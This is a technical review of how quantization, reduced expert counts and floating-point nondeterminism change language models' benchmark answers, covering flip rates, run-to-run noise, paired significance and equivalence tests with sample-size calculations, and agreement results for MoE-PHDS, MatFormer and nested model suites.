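In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. A small shift in probabilities can change the model's answer only when this margin is also small. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more often. The table gives their results on MMLU, with the original models' average margins and the share of answers that changed under one 4-bit method.

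| Model | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama2-13b | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama2-70b | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi-6b | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi-34b | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Dutta and colleagues say that wrong answers changed at least twice as often as right ones. That is true of most of their comparisons, but across five compression methods the ratio ranged from about 1.4 to 4.9. The difference in margins between right and wrong answers also varies between tests. For Llama2-7b on the harder ARC questions, the average margin was 0.042 when the model was right and 0.039 when it was wrong, so margins can explain little of why its wrong answers would change more often there.

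Bhojanapalli and colleagues had already connected margins to disagreement in 2021, though not to the balance of losses and gains. They proved that two models can give different answers only if the differences between their probabilities, summed over all the options, exceed the smaller of their two margins. If the reference setting gives B a probability 0.4 higher than D's, the reduced setting can favor D only if the fall in B's probability and the rise in D's total at least 0.4. With a margin of 0.05, the required shift is only an eighth as large.

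Wrong answers change more often than right ones, but that is only part of the explanation, because the new answer must also be right to count as a gain. Yi-34b is right on 75% of MMLU questions, so the changes in the table amount to right answers becoming wrong on 4.5% of all questions and wrong answers changing on another 4.9%. Its flip rate under this method was 7.4%, so wrong answers became right on the remaining 2.9%. That is about 60% of the wrong answers that changed, well above the one in three expected from a random choice. The same calculation for Llama2-7b gives about 45%. As Dutta and colleagues note, the remaining options are not equally likely. When a model narrowly prefers a wrong answer, its second choice is often the right one.

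Near-ties would produce about as many gains as losses even if the numbers of right and wrong answers were very unequal. On questions where a model is almost evenly split between the right option and a wrong one, its first choice is right about half the time if its probabilities are realistic. Swapping its first and second choices on these questions therefore gains about as many right answers as it loses. The many questions that the model gets right with confidence don't affect this balance, because a small disturbance doesn't change its answers to them.

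*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* supports the idea that compression acts like undirected noise. It finds that the share of first choices that change is close to the average total variation, which is the share of probability that moves. Adding random noise to the original model's scores reproduced the ratio between these two shares with a typical error of about 3%. The ratio depends on how many of the original model's margins are near zero, so the same amount of noise can flip different numbers of choices in two models.

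Losses should outnumber gains when a disturbance is large enough to overturn confident answers, since most of those are right. Blagojevich and Sunderland's results for a 9-billion-parameter model roughly fit this. The gentlest 8-bit version had 83 losses and 82 gains, and changed no answer to which the original model gave a probability above 0.67. The harshest 4-bit version had 769 losses and 472 gains, and changed some answers to which the original gave more than 0.9. The versions in between follow the pattern less closely. Another 8-bit version had 193 losses and 129 gains, a higher ratio of losses to gains than the milder 4-bit version, which had 527 and 413.

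A small, undirected disturbance can therefore leave a benchmark score almost unchanged even on a test full of near-ties, where it changes many answers.

### Shared correctness and shared error

Tests with the same high agreement can differ widely in accuracy. If 90 of 100 answers match, agreement is 90% whether 88 of the matching answers are right or only 60. The tester needs an answer key to tell these cases apart.

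Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study this problem where one model checks another's judgements. Two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims will both accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, but could both accept as many as 5%, since shared error can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. For Hannah and colleagues' accuracies of 0.709 and 0.724, this limit would allow the same wrong answer on up to 27.6% of questions.

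Two settings of one model are likely to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a Llama model with a version of it extended to handle images. When both were wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models in the study tended to share more errors.

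Even models from different companies share confident mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude all failed on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. The sample was too small to show how much more often than chance the models chose the same wrong option.

Agreement between settings is only slight reassurance that a particular answer is right, though disagreement is a useful warning. Yi-34b's 4-bit copy, for example, repeated 94.0% of the original's right answers but also 80.6% of its wrong ones. Before the copy's answer is known, the original has a 75% chance of being right. That chance rises only to about 78% if the copy gives the same answer, and falls to about 48% if it gives a different one.

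To separate these cases, a report needs at least the number of questions, the accuracy at each setting (a₁ and a₂), joint correctness (J) and answer agreement (A). The other figures can be calculated from these, as in the earlier invented test of 100 questions, where the accuracies were 75% and 73%, joint correctness was 68% and answer agreement was 82%.

| Outcome | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
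| Losses | a₁ − J | 7% |
| Gains | a₂ − J | 5% |
| Same wrong answer | A − J | 14% |
| Different wrong answers | 1 − a₁ − a₂ + 2J − A | 6% |

Kappa can also be calculated from these figures, and is 0.69 here. A report can give losses or gains instead of joint correctness, since either one determines it, but neither can replace answer agreement. The number of questions matters because, in a small test, a few chance changes can account for most of the losses and gains.

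Where there is no answer key, people can check a random sample of the matching answers to estimate how many are shared errors.

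## Separating the effect of the setting from noise

A model can give different answers to the same question at the same compute setting. Self-agreement is the share of questions on which two runs at the same setting give the same answer, and background disagreement is one minus that share. Readers need to know the background disagreement to tell how much of the disagreement between two settings comes from the settings. For example, if two runs of the full model disagree on 3% of questions, a reduced setting that disagrees with the full model on 4% may have changed very little.

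### Why a model disagrees with itself

The obvious cause of noise is sampling. Chat services usually pick each token at random, giving more likely tokens a better chance. A parameter called temperature controls how strongly they favor the likely tokens, and at temperature zero the model always writes the most likely one. Testers often choose temperature zero to make their results repeatable, but the results may still vary because of rounding.

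Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

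A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among many small computing units, and the way it splits them determines the order in which the numbers are added. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, the software and the number of requests in the batch. A 2025 analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, concludes that batch size is the main reason public services give varying answers at temperature zero. Batch size changes with server load, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests.

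As with quantization, these rounding differences rarely change which token is chosen unless two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities between runs, which can reveal variation too small to change any token.

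Long replies contain more places where this can happen. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 was 9.15 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. A model of the same size that doesn't write out long reasoning had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME.

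Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits removed nearly all of this variation. A tester can use 32-bit arithmetic to isolate the effect of a setting such as a lower expert count. But if the service runs in 16 bits, its users will still see the variation that the test removed.

### How much changes when the setting does not

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, measured flips on 25,282 benchmark questions with Llama-3.1 8B. They first tested four changes that are lossless in theory, meaning they would change no answers if computers did not round numbers, and then tested compressed versions of the model.

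| Change from the original run | Flip rate | Net accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same command, run again | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| Different serving software | 2.76% | +0.08 |
| 8-bit weights | 4.45% | −0.11 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.71% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 9.03% | −0.79 |
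| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 |

Kübler and colleagues argue that Dutta and colleagues, in using the flip rate, overlook that answers also flip without any optimization. A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, the assumption that testers try to reject, and zero flips is clearly the wrong one. Kübler and colleagues say that there is "no principled way" to choose another, and that testers should look for a fall in accuracy instead. Their best evidence is that, of the two versions with flip rates of 8.71% and 9.03%, one scored slightly better than the original and the other was clearly worse.

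Kübler and colleagues are right that a flip rate above zero proves nothing. But a tester can measure the background flip rate, as they did, and compare the compressed version with it. The FP8 version's flip rate was more than six times that of a rerun and three times that of the largest lossless change. They suggest that a rule flagging this version for its flips would raise a false alarm. That is reasonable if the rule is meant to detect whether the model got worse, since accuracy was stable. But if it is meant to detect inconsistent answers, the flag would be justified, because about one in eleven answers changed between right and wrong.

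Blagojevich and Sunderland directly compared the effect of compression with background noise. They counted how many of the same 2,400 answers changed for their two multiple-choice models, including changes from one wrong option to another.

| Change | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
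| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit | 139 | 84 to 136 |

They had predicted that one 8-bit format would be indistinguishable from a restart, but on the smaller model it changed 51 answers, while restarting the 16-bit version changed none. For short answers like these, most of the disagreement after compression comes from the compression rather than from variation between runs. That may not hold for long reasoning, where Yuan and colleagues found much more variation between runs.

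One repeat is not enough to measure the background noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger model's 4-bit version a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on 4 questions and from the first run's on 22. They could not identify the cause, but unlike the later runs, the first had compiled the model's code from scratch and processed a longer list of questions. A tester who compared only the second and third runs would have underestimated the background noise by a factor of five.

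The background rate at which repeated runs diverge can also differ between settings, so the tester has to repeat runs at both. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite an experiment by Patodiya in which servers reused stored calculations for the beginnings of prompts. Repeated runs diverged in 37.4% of multi-step agent tasks at 16 bits and in 82.5% at 4 bits. When the servers did not reuse calculations, every repeated run matched exactly.

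Subtracting the background from the disagreement between settings does not reliably isolate the effect of the setting, because changes from different sources do not simply add up. On the smaller model, switching to vLLM changed 8 answers, and switching from 16 to 8 bits within vLLM changed 51. The 8-bit answers differed from the original ones on only 47 questions because some of the changes cancelled. It is better to keep the serving software fixed and change only the setting.

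### When settings agree with each other more than with themselves

When outputs are sampled, a setting can agree with another setting more often than with itself. Suppose the reference setting answers a question with A 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time. Two runs at this setting both give A with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both give B with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. A reduced setting that always answers A agrees with the reference 80% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the reference agrees with itself.

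Subtracting the reference's background disagreement of 32% from the 20% disagreement between the settings gives −12%, which is meaningless as an estimate of what the setting changed. The error comes from ignoring the reduced setting's self-agreement, which is 100%.

The comparison works if it uses the average self-agreement of the two settings. Let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the two settings give answer v. If the runs are independent, then

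½[Σ p(v)² + Σ q(v)²] − Σ p(v)q(v) = ½ Σ [p(v) − q(v)]².

The left side is the average self-agreement minus the agreement between settings, which one could call excess disagreement. The right side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if each answer has the same probability at both settings. In the example, the average self-agreement is 84% and the settings agree 80% of the time, so the excess disagreement is 4 percentage points.

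Excess disagreement can be very small even when a setting substantially reduces accuracy. Suppose the reduced setting answers A 70% of the time instead of 80%. The excess is ½(0.1² + 0.1²), or 1 point, but if A is the right answer, accuracy on that question has fallen by 10 points. Comparing answers one pair at a time hides most of the change behind random variation. A tester who samples answers should therefore also report accuracy, and run each question many times if the budget allows.

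Testing both settings at temperature zero largely avoids the problem, but it changes what the test measures. In the example, both settings would answer A every time and agree perfectly, although users of the sampled service would get B 20% or 30% of the time.

### Using run-to-run variation to define "lossless"

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* calls a compressed model task-lossless if its accuracy stays within the original model's own variation between sampled runs, which is about 1% on benchmark scores. In practice, the compressed model has to retain at least 99% of the original's score, averaged over several benchmarks and three runs.

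This target is sensible for engineering but is weak evidence of reliability, because the noisier the original model is, the more easily a copy stays within its variation. The average can also hide a larger fall on one test. A copy of Llama-3.3-70B with 3.59 bits per weight met the target with 99.1%, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 70.78% to 68.25%.

The paper's stricter criterion, distribution-lossless, compares token probabilities instead of scores. It uses the expected acceptance rate, Σ min[p(v), q(v)] averaged over positions in a text, where p(v) and q(v) are now the probabilities of token v under the original and the copy. This is the highest rate at which the two could sample the same token if their sampling were coordinated. The target is about 99%.

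Coordination removes the paradox from the previous example. If two settings both assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the same two answers, the acceptance rate is 100%, although independent runs agree only 68% of the time. If one setting's probabilities shift to 0.7 and 0.3, the rate falls to 90%. This 10-point drop reflects the size of the shift much better than the 1-point excess does.

The two criteria can conflict. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B made with another method retained 99.9% of the original's score but had an acceptance rate of only 95.4%. With Qwen3-8B, the copy that met the stricter criterion retained 99.3% of the original's score, while a smaller copy that met only the looser one retained 100.3%. Benchmark scores are too noisy to rank copies this close to the original.

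An acceptance rate of 99% applies to one token at a time, when both versions have the same preceding text and their choices are coordinated, which they would not be for two real users. It therefore doesn't mean that 99% of answers would agree.

### Testing for a fall in accuracy

Kübler and colleagues adapt a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the questions that flipped. If the two settings are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many losses as the tester observed. With b losses and c gains, it is

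p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c,

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the flips. A common convention is to call a fall statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The earlier invented test of 100 questions had 7 losses and 5 gains. The chance of at least 7 heads in 12 tosses is 1,586/4,096, or 39%, so the two-point fall in accuracy could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, there would be 70 losses and 50 gains. The chance of at least 70 heads in 120 tosses is about 4%, so the same two-point fall would be significant.

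Background disagreement makes a real fall in accuracy harder for this test to detect, but it doesn't make false alarms more common, because when two settings are equally accurate, flips due to noise are as likely to be gains as losses. None of the four lossless changes produced a significant result.

Comparing the two settings question by question also makes the test much more sensitive than treating their accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. When the settings are equally accurate, the standard error of the net accuracy change is √(F/N), where F is the flip rate and N the number of questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, with accuracy near 50% and a flip rate of 10%, treating the two runs as unrelated would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large. With their paired test, they could detect an accuracy drop of only 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter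 model.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks: pooling all the questions, looking for the clearest fall on a single benchmark, and combining the benchmarks' p-values. They flag a version if any of the three gives a p-value below 0.05, so the risk of a false alarm could be as high as 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations. The choice of method can affect the result. For the version with 8-bit weights, pooling gave a p-value of 0.21, but the other two methods gave p-values just over 0.01.

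They also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because those use compute without helping to detect a fall. This is good advice for McNemar's test, but dropping those questions would distort a measurement of agreement. When they removed questions whose result had never changed in ten noisy runs, the flip rate on MMLU-Pro for the version with 8-bit attention and cache rose from 15.5% to 24.4%, even though the model was the same, because the remaining questions were less stable.

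### Testing whether accuracy is equivalent

Failing to find a significant fall in accuracy doesn't show that there was none. In the 100-question test, the 90% confidence interval for the net accuracy change runs from about −7.7 to +3.7 points, so the result is compatible with no change but also with a serious loss. Counting a non-significant result as a pass would also make tests with fewer questions easier to pass, because they are less able to detect a loss.

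Singh therefore recommends an equivalence test called TOST (two one-sided tests), in which the developer has to show that any difference is small.

1. Before seeing any results, declare an equivalence margin m, the largest change in accuracy that will count as immaterial.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall of m or more.
3. Test whether they also rule out a rise of m or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

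This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. For this interval, each loss counts as −1, each gain as +1 and every other question as 0. The mean of these scores is the net accuracy change Δ, and its standard error is √[(F − Δ²)/N]. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of Δ.

A change can be statistically significant and still be within the margin. In Kübler and colleagues' data, the version with 8-bit attention and cache lost 0.79 points, with an interval from about −1.10 to −0.48. It was almost certainly worse than the original, but it would pass with a margin of 2 points. Whether a 2-point loss is acceptable depends on what the model is used for.

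Singh gives a formula for the number of questions an equivalence test needs. If the true change is zero,

N = F(1.645 + 0.842)²/m².

Here 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level of each test, and 0.842 is meant to give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing when the settings are equally accurate. For a flip rate of 12% and a margin of 2 points, the result is 1,855 questions.

That number gives only about 60% power. With 1,855 questions, the standard error is 0.80 points, so the interval fits inside the margin only if the observed change is within 0.68 points of zero. If the true change is zero, the observed change has a 20% chance of being too far below zero and a 20% chance of being too far above, but the formula allows for only the first. To keep the total risk at 20%, each side can have only 10%, so the 0.842 in the formula becomes 1.282 and the requirement rises to about 2,570 questions.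 Singh's other figures for a true change of zero need the same increase of about 39%.

These are the corrected requirements for several flip rates and margins, again assuming no true change.

| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 |
| 12% | 10,280 | 2,570 | 1,140 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,900 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. That number also rises with the flip rate, and the difficulty of the questions affects it only by changing the flip rate. In Singh's survey of public evaluation records, compressed models typically flipped 14% of answers on MMLU but only 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test, so GPQA would need about a third as many questions.

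The test also needs more questions if the setting causes a small real fall. With a flip rate of 12%, a 2-point margin and a true fall of 1 point, it needs about 7,400 questions for 80% power. A developer who expects a small fall should plan for the larger sample, because otherwise a setting whose true fall is within the margin will probably fail the test.

### Testing agreement itself

Two settings can have equivalent accuracy and still disagree on many answers, because an equivalence test measures only the net change in correct answers. In Kübler and colleagues' study, the interval for the FP8 version's change in accuracy was roughly −0.3 to +0.4 points, so it would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of half a point, even though 8.71% of its answers had changed between right and wrong.

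A claim about agreement needs its own limit and test. Suppose an operator wants to show that two settings disagree on fewer than 5% of questions. The null hypothesis is that the true disagreement rate is 5% or more. The tester counts the questions on which the answers differ and uses a binomial test to calculate the probability of a count that low or lower if the true rate were exactly 5%. The claim passes if that probability is at most 5%.

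If D₀ is the limit and D₁ is the true disagreement rate, the number of questions for 80% power is approximately

N = {[1.645√(D₀(1 − D₀)) + 0.842√(D₁(1 − D₁))]/(D₀ − D₁)}².

For a limit of 5% and a true rate of 3%, this gives about 630 questions. The claim would pass if at most 22 of the 630 answers differed, which is 3.5%. An observed rate of 4.5% would be below the limit but would not pass, because a true rate of 5% could easily produce it.

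The number of questions needed rises steeply as the true disagreement rate approaches the limit, reaching about 2,740 at a true rate of 4%. Observing no disagreements doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that none of 2,400 answers had changed between two runs, but could only conclude that the true rate was probably below 0.15%.

Background disagreement matters more here than in a test of accuracy because it always counts against the claim. If two runs of the reference setting disagree on 4% of questions, a reduced setting that behaves identically will also disagree with the reference on 4%, and will need those 2,740 questions to pass a 5% limit. If the background disagreement is 6%, even an identical setting should not pass.

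Whether a test should count disagreement caused by noise depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that users will get consistent answers, the test should count all disagreement, because knowing that the server's arithmetic caused the difference doesn't help a user who gets two different answers. An engineer choosing between settings wants to know how much disagreement the setting adds, and can instead set a limit on disagreement beyond what noise causes.

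Estimating the excess takes at least two runs at each setting. With two, the tester compares each reference run with each reduced run, making four comparisons per question, and takes the share that disagree. The tester then subtracts the average background disagreement of the two settings on that question, and averages the results over all questions. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can use the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement and recalculating the average each time. Each question must be drawn with all its runs, because answers to the same question are not independent data points.

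### A procedure for comparing settings

Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines for claims that two models are equivalent:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net accuracy change.
4. State the number of questions used and the number required.
5. Release the result for each question.

None of the 16 published claims that Singh audited had declared a margin.

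Singh illustrates the standard with two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems. A conventional report would give only the two scores, which are 0.58 points apart. The fuller report also gives the share of problems that changed from right to wrong (9.1%) and from wrong to right (8.5%), and the number of problems a 2-point margin would require (2,730, or about 3,780 after the correction for power). The test was therefore too small to support a claim of equivalence, although it doesn't show that the versions differ.

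The standard covers accuracy well, but its five lines omit answer agreement and background disagreement, which a claim about consistency also needs. A fuller procedure for comparing compute settings could go like this.

1. **Hold everything else fixed.** Use the same hardware, serving software, batch size, prompts and rule for extracting answers, and record which low-level code actually ran. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's setup, whether an optional software package was installed determined which code ran for one type of layer, without any notice to the user. That alone changed 10 to 14 of the 2,400 answers.

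2. **Declare the limits.** Before the main test, choose a margin for accuracy and a separate limit for disagreement, and say whether the second applies to total or excess disagreement. Both should come from what the application can tolerate. A difference that the developer has already measured is a result, and can't also serve as the margin.

3. **Run a pilot and calculate the sample size.** The pilot estimates the flip rate, the disagreement rate and the background. A small one is imprecise: 24 flips in 200 questions is 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. It is safer to plan for the upper end. If the accuracy and agreement tests need different numbers of questions, use the larger.

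4. **Repeat the runs at every setting.** Include restarts, and the changes in load that the real service will experience. Three runs give three pairs to compare, and the largest difference among them is a more cautious estimate of the background than the first one measured. Repeats make the estimates for each question more precise, but they don't increase the number of questions.

5. **Report losses and gains separately.** Give both accuracies, answer agreement and self-agreement at each setting, with confidence intervals. Then report the result of the equivalence test and of the agreement test, even if one of them fails. If the test was too small, say that it was inconclusive.

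6. **Check every pair of settings that users might encounter.** To claim that five settings are all equivalent, all ten pairs have to pass. This needs no statistical correction for making many comparisons, because one failure is enough to defeat the claim, but it does take more questions to have a good chance of passing them all. A search for any pair with a fall in accuracy does need a correction. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

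7. **Release the answers question by question, including the repeated runs.** Other people can then apply a stricter margin, or check whether the disagreements are concentrated in the questions that matter to them.

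## Testing models built to run at several settings

Some developers train a model to run at several compute settings. If the training works, the model's answers should agree across settings more often than those of an ordinary model whose operator lowers the setting. The most direct evidence comes from MoE-PHDS, a fine-tuning method that Hannah and colleagues at Apple published in September 2025. They found that the fine-tuned model's answers agreed across settings more often than the answers of pairs of separately trained models, but such pairs would often disagree even at the same setting.

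### Fine-tuning with a varying number of experts

PHDS stands for "post hoc declared sparsity", meaning that the operator chooses the number of experts, k, after training. The method takes a mixture-of-experts model already pretrained at one value of k and adds a short period of further training in two phases.

In the first phase, the software draws k at random for each training step, for example from 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and trains the model to predict text with that many experts. Experts left out of a step keep a weight of one millionth, which hardly affects the output but lets a little of the training signal reach them. The second phase uses a single low value of k. Hannah and colleagues added it because what the model learns with many experts active interferes when only a few are. In their agreement experiment, the second phase began after 10,000 steps, about 94% of the way through the first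 pass over the data.

The training objective at every k is ordinary text prediction. Training does not reward the model for giving the same answer at two values of k, so any rise in agreement is a side effect.

The agreement experiment used three small Apple models, each with about a billion parameters and 16 experts per layer. Apple pretrained one with 2 active experts, one with 4 and one with 6. Hannah and colleagues then fine-tuned them on common-sense questions in up to three ways: at the original k, at a single lower k, or with PHDS. They tested each version on 1,000 questions from each of eight tasks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

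| Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 experts | 2 experts | 69.6 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 experts | 4 experts | 66.1 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| 4 experts | 2 experts | 69.9 | 71.9 | 70.5 | 56.9 | 21.2 |
| 4 experts | PHDS: 2 to 4, then 3 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| 6 experts | 6 experts | 44.4 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
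| 6 experts | 4 experts | 48.3 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| 6 experts | PHDS: 4 and 5, then 4 | 47.8 | 68.1 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 74.0 |

PHDS raised the four-expert model's score at k = 2 by 4.7 points over the ordinary version. It did little for the six-expert model at k = 4, where all three versions scored about 72%. Raising k can also sharply lower the score. When run with six experts, the model pretrained with two got only one of 8,000 questions right. Guessing would do far better, so the model had probably stopped writing its answers in the form the strict scoring rule required.

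PHDS made little difference to accuracy on two public models, OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. After ordinary fine-tuning, OLMoE scored 70.5% with its usual eight experts, 69.7% with six and 66.5% with four. The PHDS versions scored within about a point of these figures at each setting. Hannah and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning often works and that PHDS mainly helps models that have had less tuning.

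### What the gain in agreement compares

Hannah and colleagues compared the agreement between one PHDS model's answers at two values of k with the agreement between two separate models, each running at the k it was pretrained with. They used two such pairs as baselines. One was the two-expert model at k = 2 and the four-expert model at k = 4, and the other was the four-expert model at k = 4 and the six-expert model at k = 6. The PHDS models' answers agreed 7 to 22% more often than those of the baseline pairs at the same values of k.

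It is unclear from the text whether these percentages are relative or in percentage points, and the absolute agreement rates appear only in a chart. If the separate models agreed on 65% of questions, for example, a relative gain of 22% would raise agreement to 79%, while a gain of 22 points would raise it to 87%.

Given the accuracies in the table, the PHDS models can have agreed on at most 98.5% of questions between two and four experts, and at most 98.0% between four and six. A gain of 22% is therefore possible only if the separate models agreed on at most 81% of questions for a relative gain, or 76% for a gain in percentage points. So in at least one of the comparisons, the separate models gave different answers to at least 19% of questions, although their accuracies were within about two points of each other.

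Separately trained models can be expected to disagree that much. The two models in each pair differ in all their weights as well as in k, because each was pretrained separately. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that even image classifiers that differed only in the randomness of their training disagreed on more than half of the pictures they misclassified. The PHDS model changes only k, so its higher agreement could come from the PHDS training or simply from using one set of weights instead of two.

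The natural control is an ordinary model running at both values of k. Hannah and colleagues had the answers needed for this control, because their table includes the ordinary four-expert model's accuracy at k = 2 and k = 4, but they left this pair out of the comparison they report. The accuracies suggest that the result might have depended on which values of k were compared. Between two and four experts, the ordinary model's agreement can't exceed 94.1%, so PHDS had room to do better. Between four and six experts, the ordinary model's limit is 98.8%, slightly higher than the PHDS model's, and the accuracies don't suggest that PHDS made answers more stable.

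Another control would be to keep k fixed and change only the weights. The ordinary four-expert and six-expert models score 72.0% and 72.2% when both run with four experts. If they disagree about as often as the baseline pairs do, separate training, rather than the change in k, explains most of the baseline's disagreement.

Based on the published comparison, an operator who would otherwise switch between two models can expect steadier answers from a single PHDS model. But the operator could also lower k in an ordinary model without any special training, which Hannah and colleagues show often does little harm to accuracy. They give no evidence that PHDS improves agreement compared with doing this.

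*A Recipe for an Elastic Mixture*, a 2026 paper on a related method, uses a better control. It continues training Qwen3-30B-A3B while randomly masking experts, then compares the result with a copy given the same amount of extra training without masking. The two copies perform equally well with all experts available, but the masked one has much lower loss (prediction error) when many are missing. This comparison isolates the effect of masking on loss, and the same design would work for measuring its effect on agreement.

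Hannah and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once. With 8,000 questions, the choice of questions makes an agreement rate uncertain by only about one percentage point either way. A second fine-tuning run could change the rate by more than that, but nobody has measured by how much. The six-expert model's accuracy at k = 4 was between 70.4% and 72.4% under nearly all the PHDS schedules they tried, but 62.3% under one. One run per schedule isn't enough to tell whether the schedule or chance caused the drop.

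They left out coding, summarization and other tasks with long outputs, and they note that some of the gains may reflect a change of style rather than ability. The results for OLMoE suggest that multiple-choice questions understate the effect of large cuts in k. When k fell from eight to four, accuracy fell by a relative 6% on multiple-choice questions and 23% on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own short answer. Longer replies give the two settings more chances to diverge, so the agreement figures may not hold for ordinary conversation.

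### Shared weights and imitation in nested models

Researchers had measured agreement in nested models two years before MoE-PHDS, for a different purpose. In *MatFormer*, Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) trained language models of up to 850 million parameters, each containing three smaller models. The smaller models use only the first eighth, quarter or half of the neurons in part of each layer. At each training step, the researchers trained one of the four sizes, chosen at random, to predict text.

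Consistency here is the percentage of matching tokens when two models continue the same text. The smaller models were up to 11.5% more consistent with the largest model than separately trained models of the same sizes were with their own largest model. As with MoE-PHDS, it is unclear from the main text whether the gain is relative or in percentage points, and the baseline models again differ in weights as well as size.

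Devvrit and colleagues wanted consistency mainly for speculative decoding, a way of generating text faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and a large model checks them all at once and discards everything after the first one it rejects. The final text is as good as if the large model had written it alone, so disagreement only slows generation. With the nested models, speculative decoding was 1.14 times as fast as ordinary generation on one test and 1.11 times as fast on another, compared with 1.10 and 1.08 with separate models.

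Separately trained models can be a very weak baseline, as an experiment on image search shows. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the search looks for stored images with similar lists. Devvrit and colleagues encoded the stored images with the largest model and the search images with a smaller one. A nested model with 40% fewer parameters lost less than 0.5% in accuracy, while separately trained small models found almost nothing, even though they were good classifiers. Training two encoders separately does nothing to make them represent the same image with similar numbers, so nearly any pair with shared weights would do better.

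*Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports a similar gain in token agreement. Godey and Artzi nested models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so that each larger model runs all of the next smaller one and then adds its own layers. The middle model is the first 34 of the largest model's 39 layers. The nested models predicted held-out text about as well as separately trained models, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) within 1.4% at every size. The middle and largest nested models agreed on the next token 5.7% more often than their separately trained counterparts did. Since perplexity was so similar, better prediction can't explain much of the gain.

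Godey and Artzi attribute the gain to the combination of shared weights and distillation. In their distillation, the smaller models learn during training to imitate the largest model's probabilities as well as to predict the text. Their comparison with separate models changes both weight sharing and distillation, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

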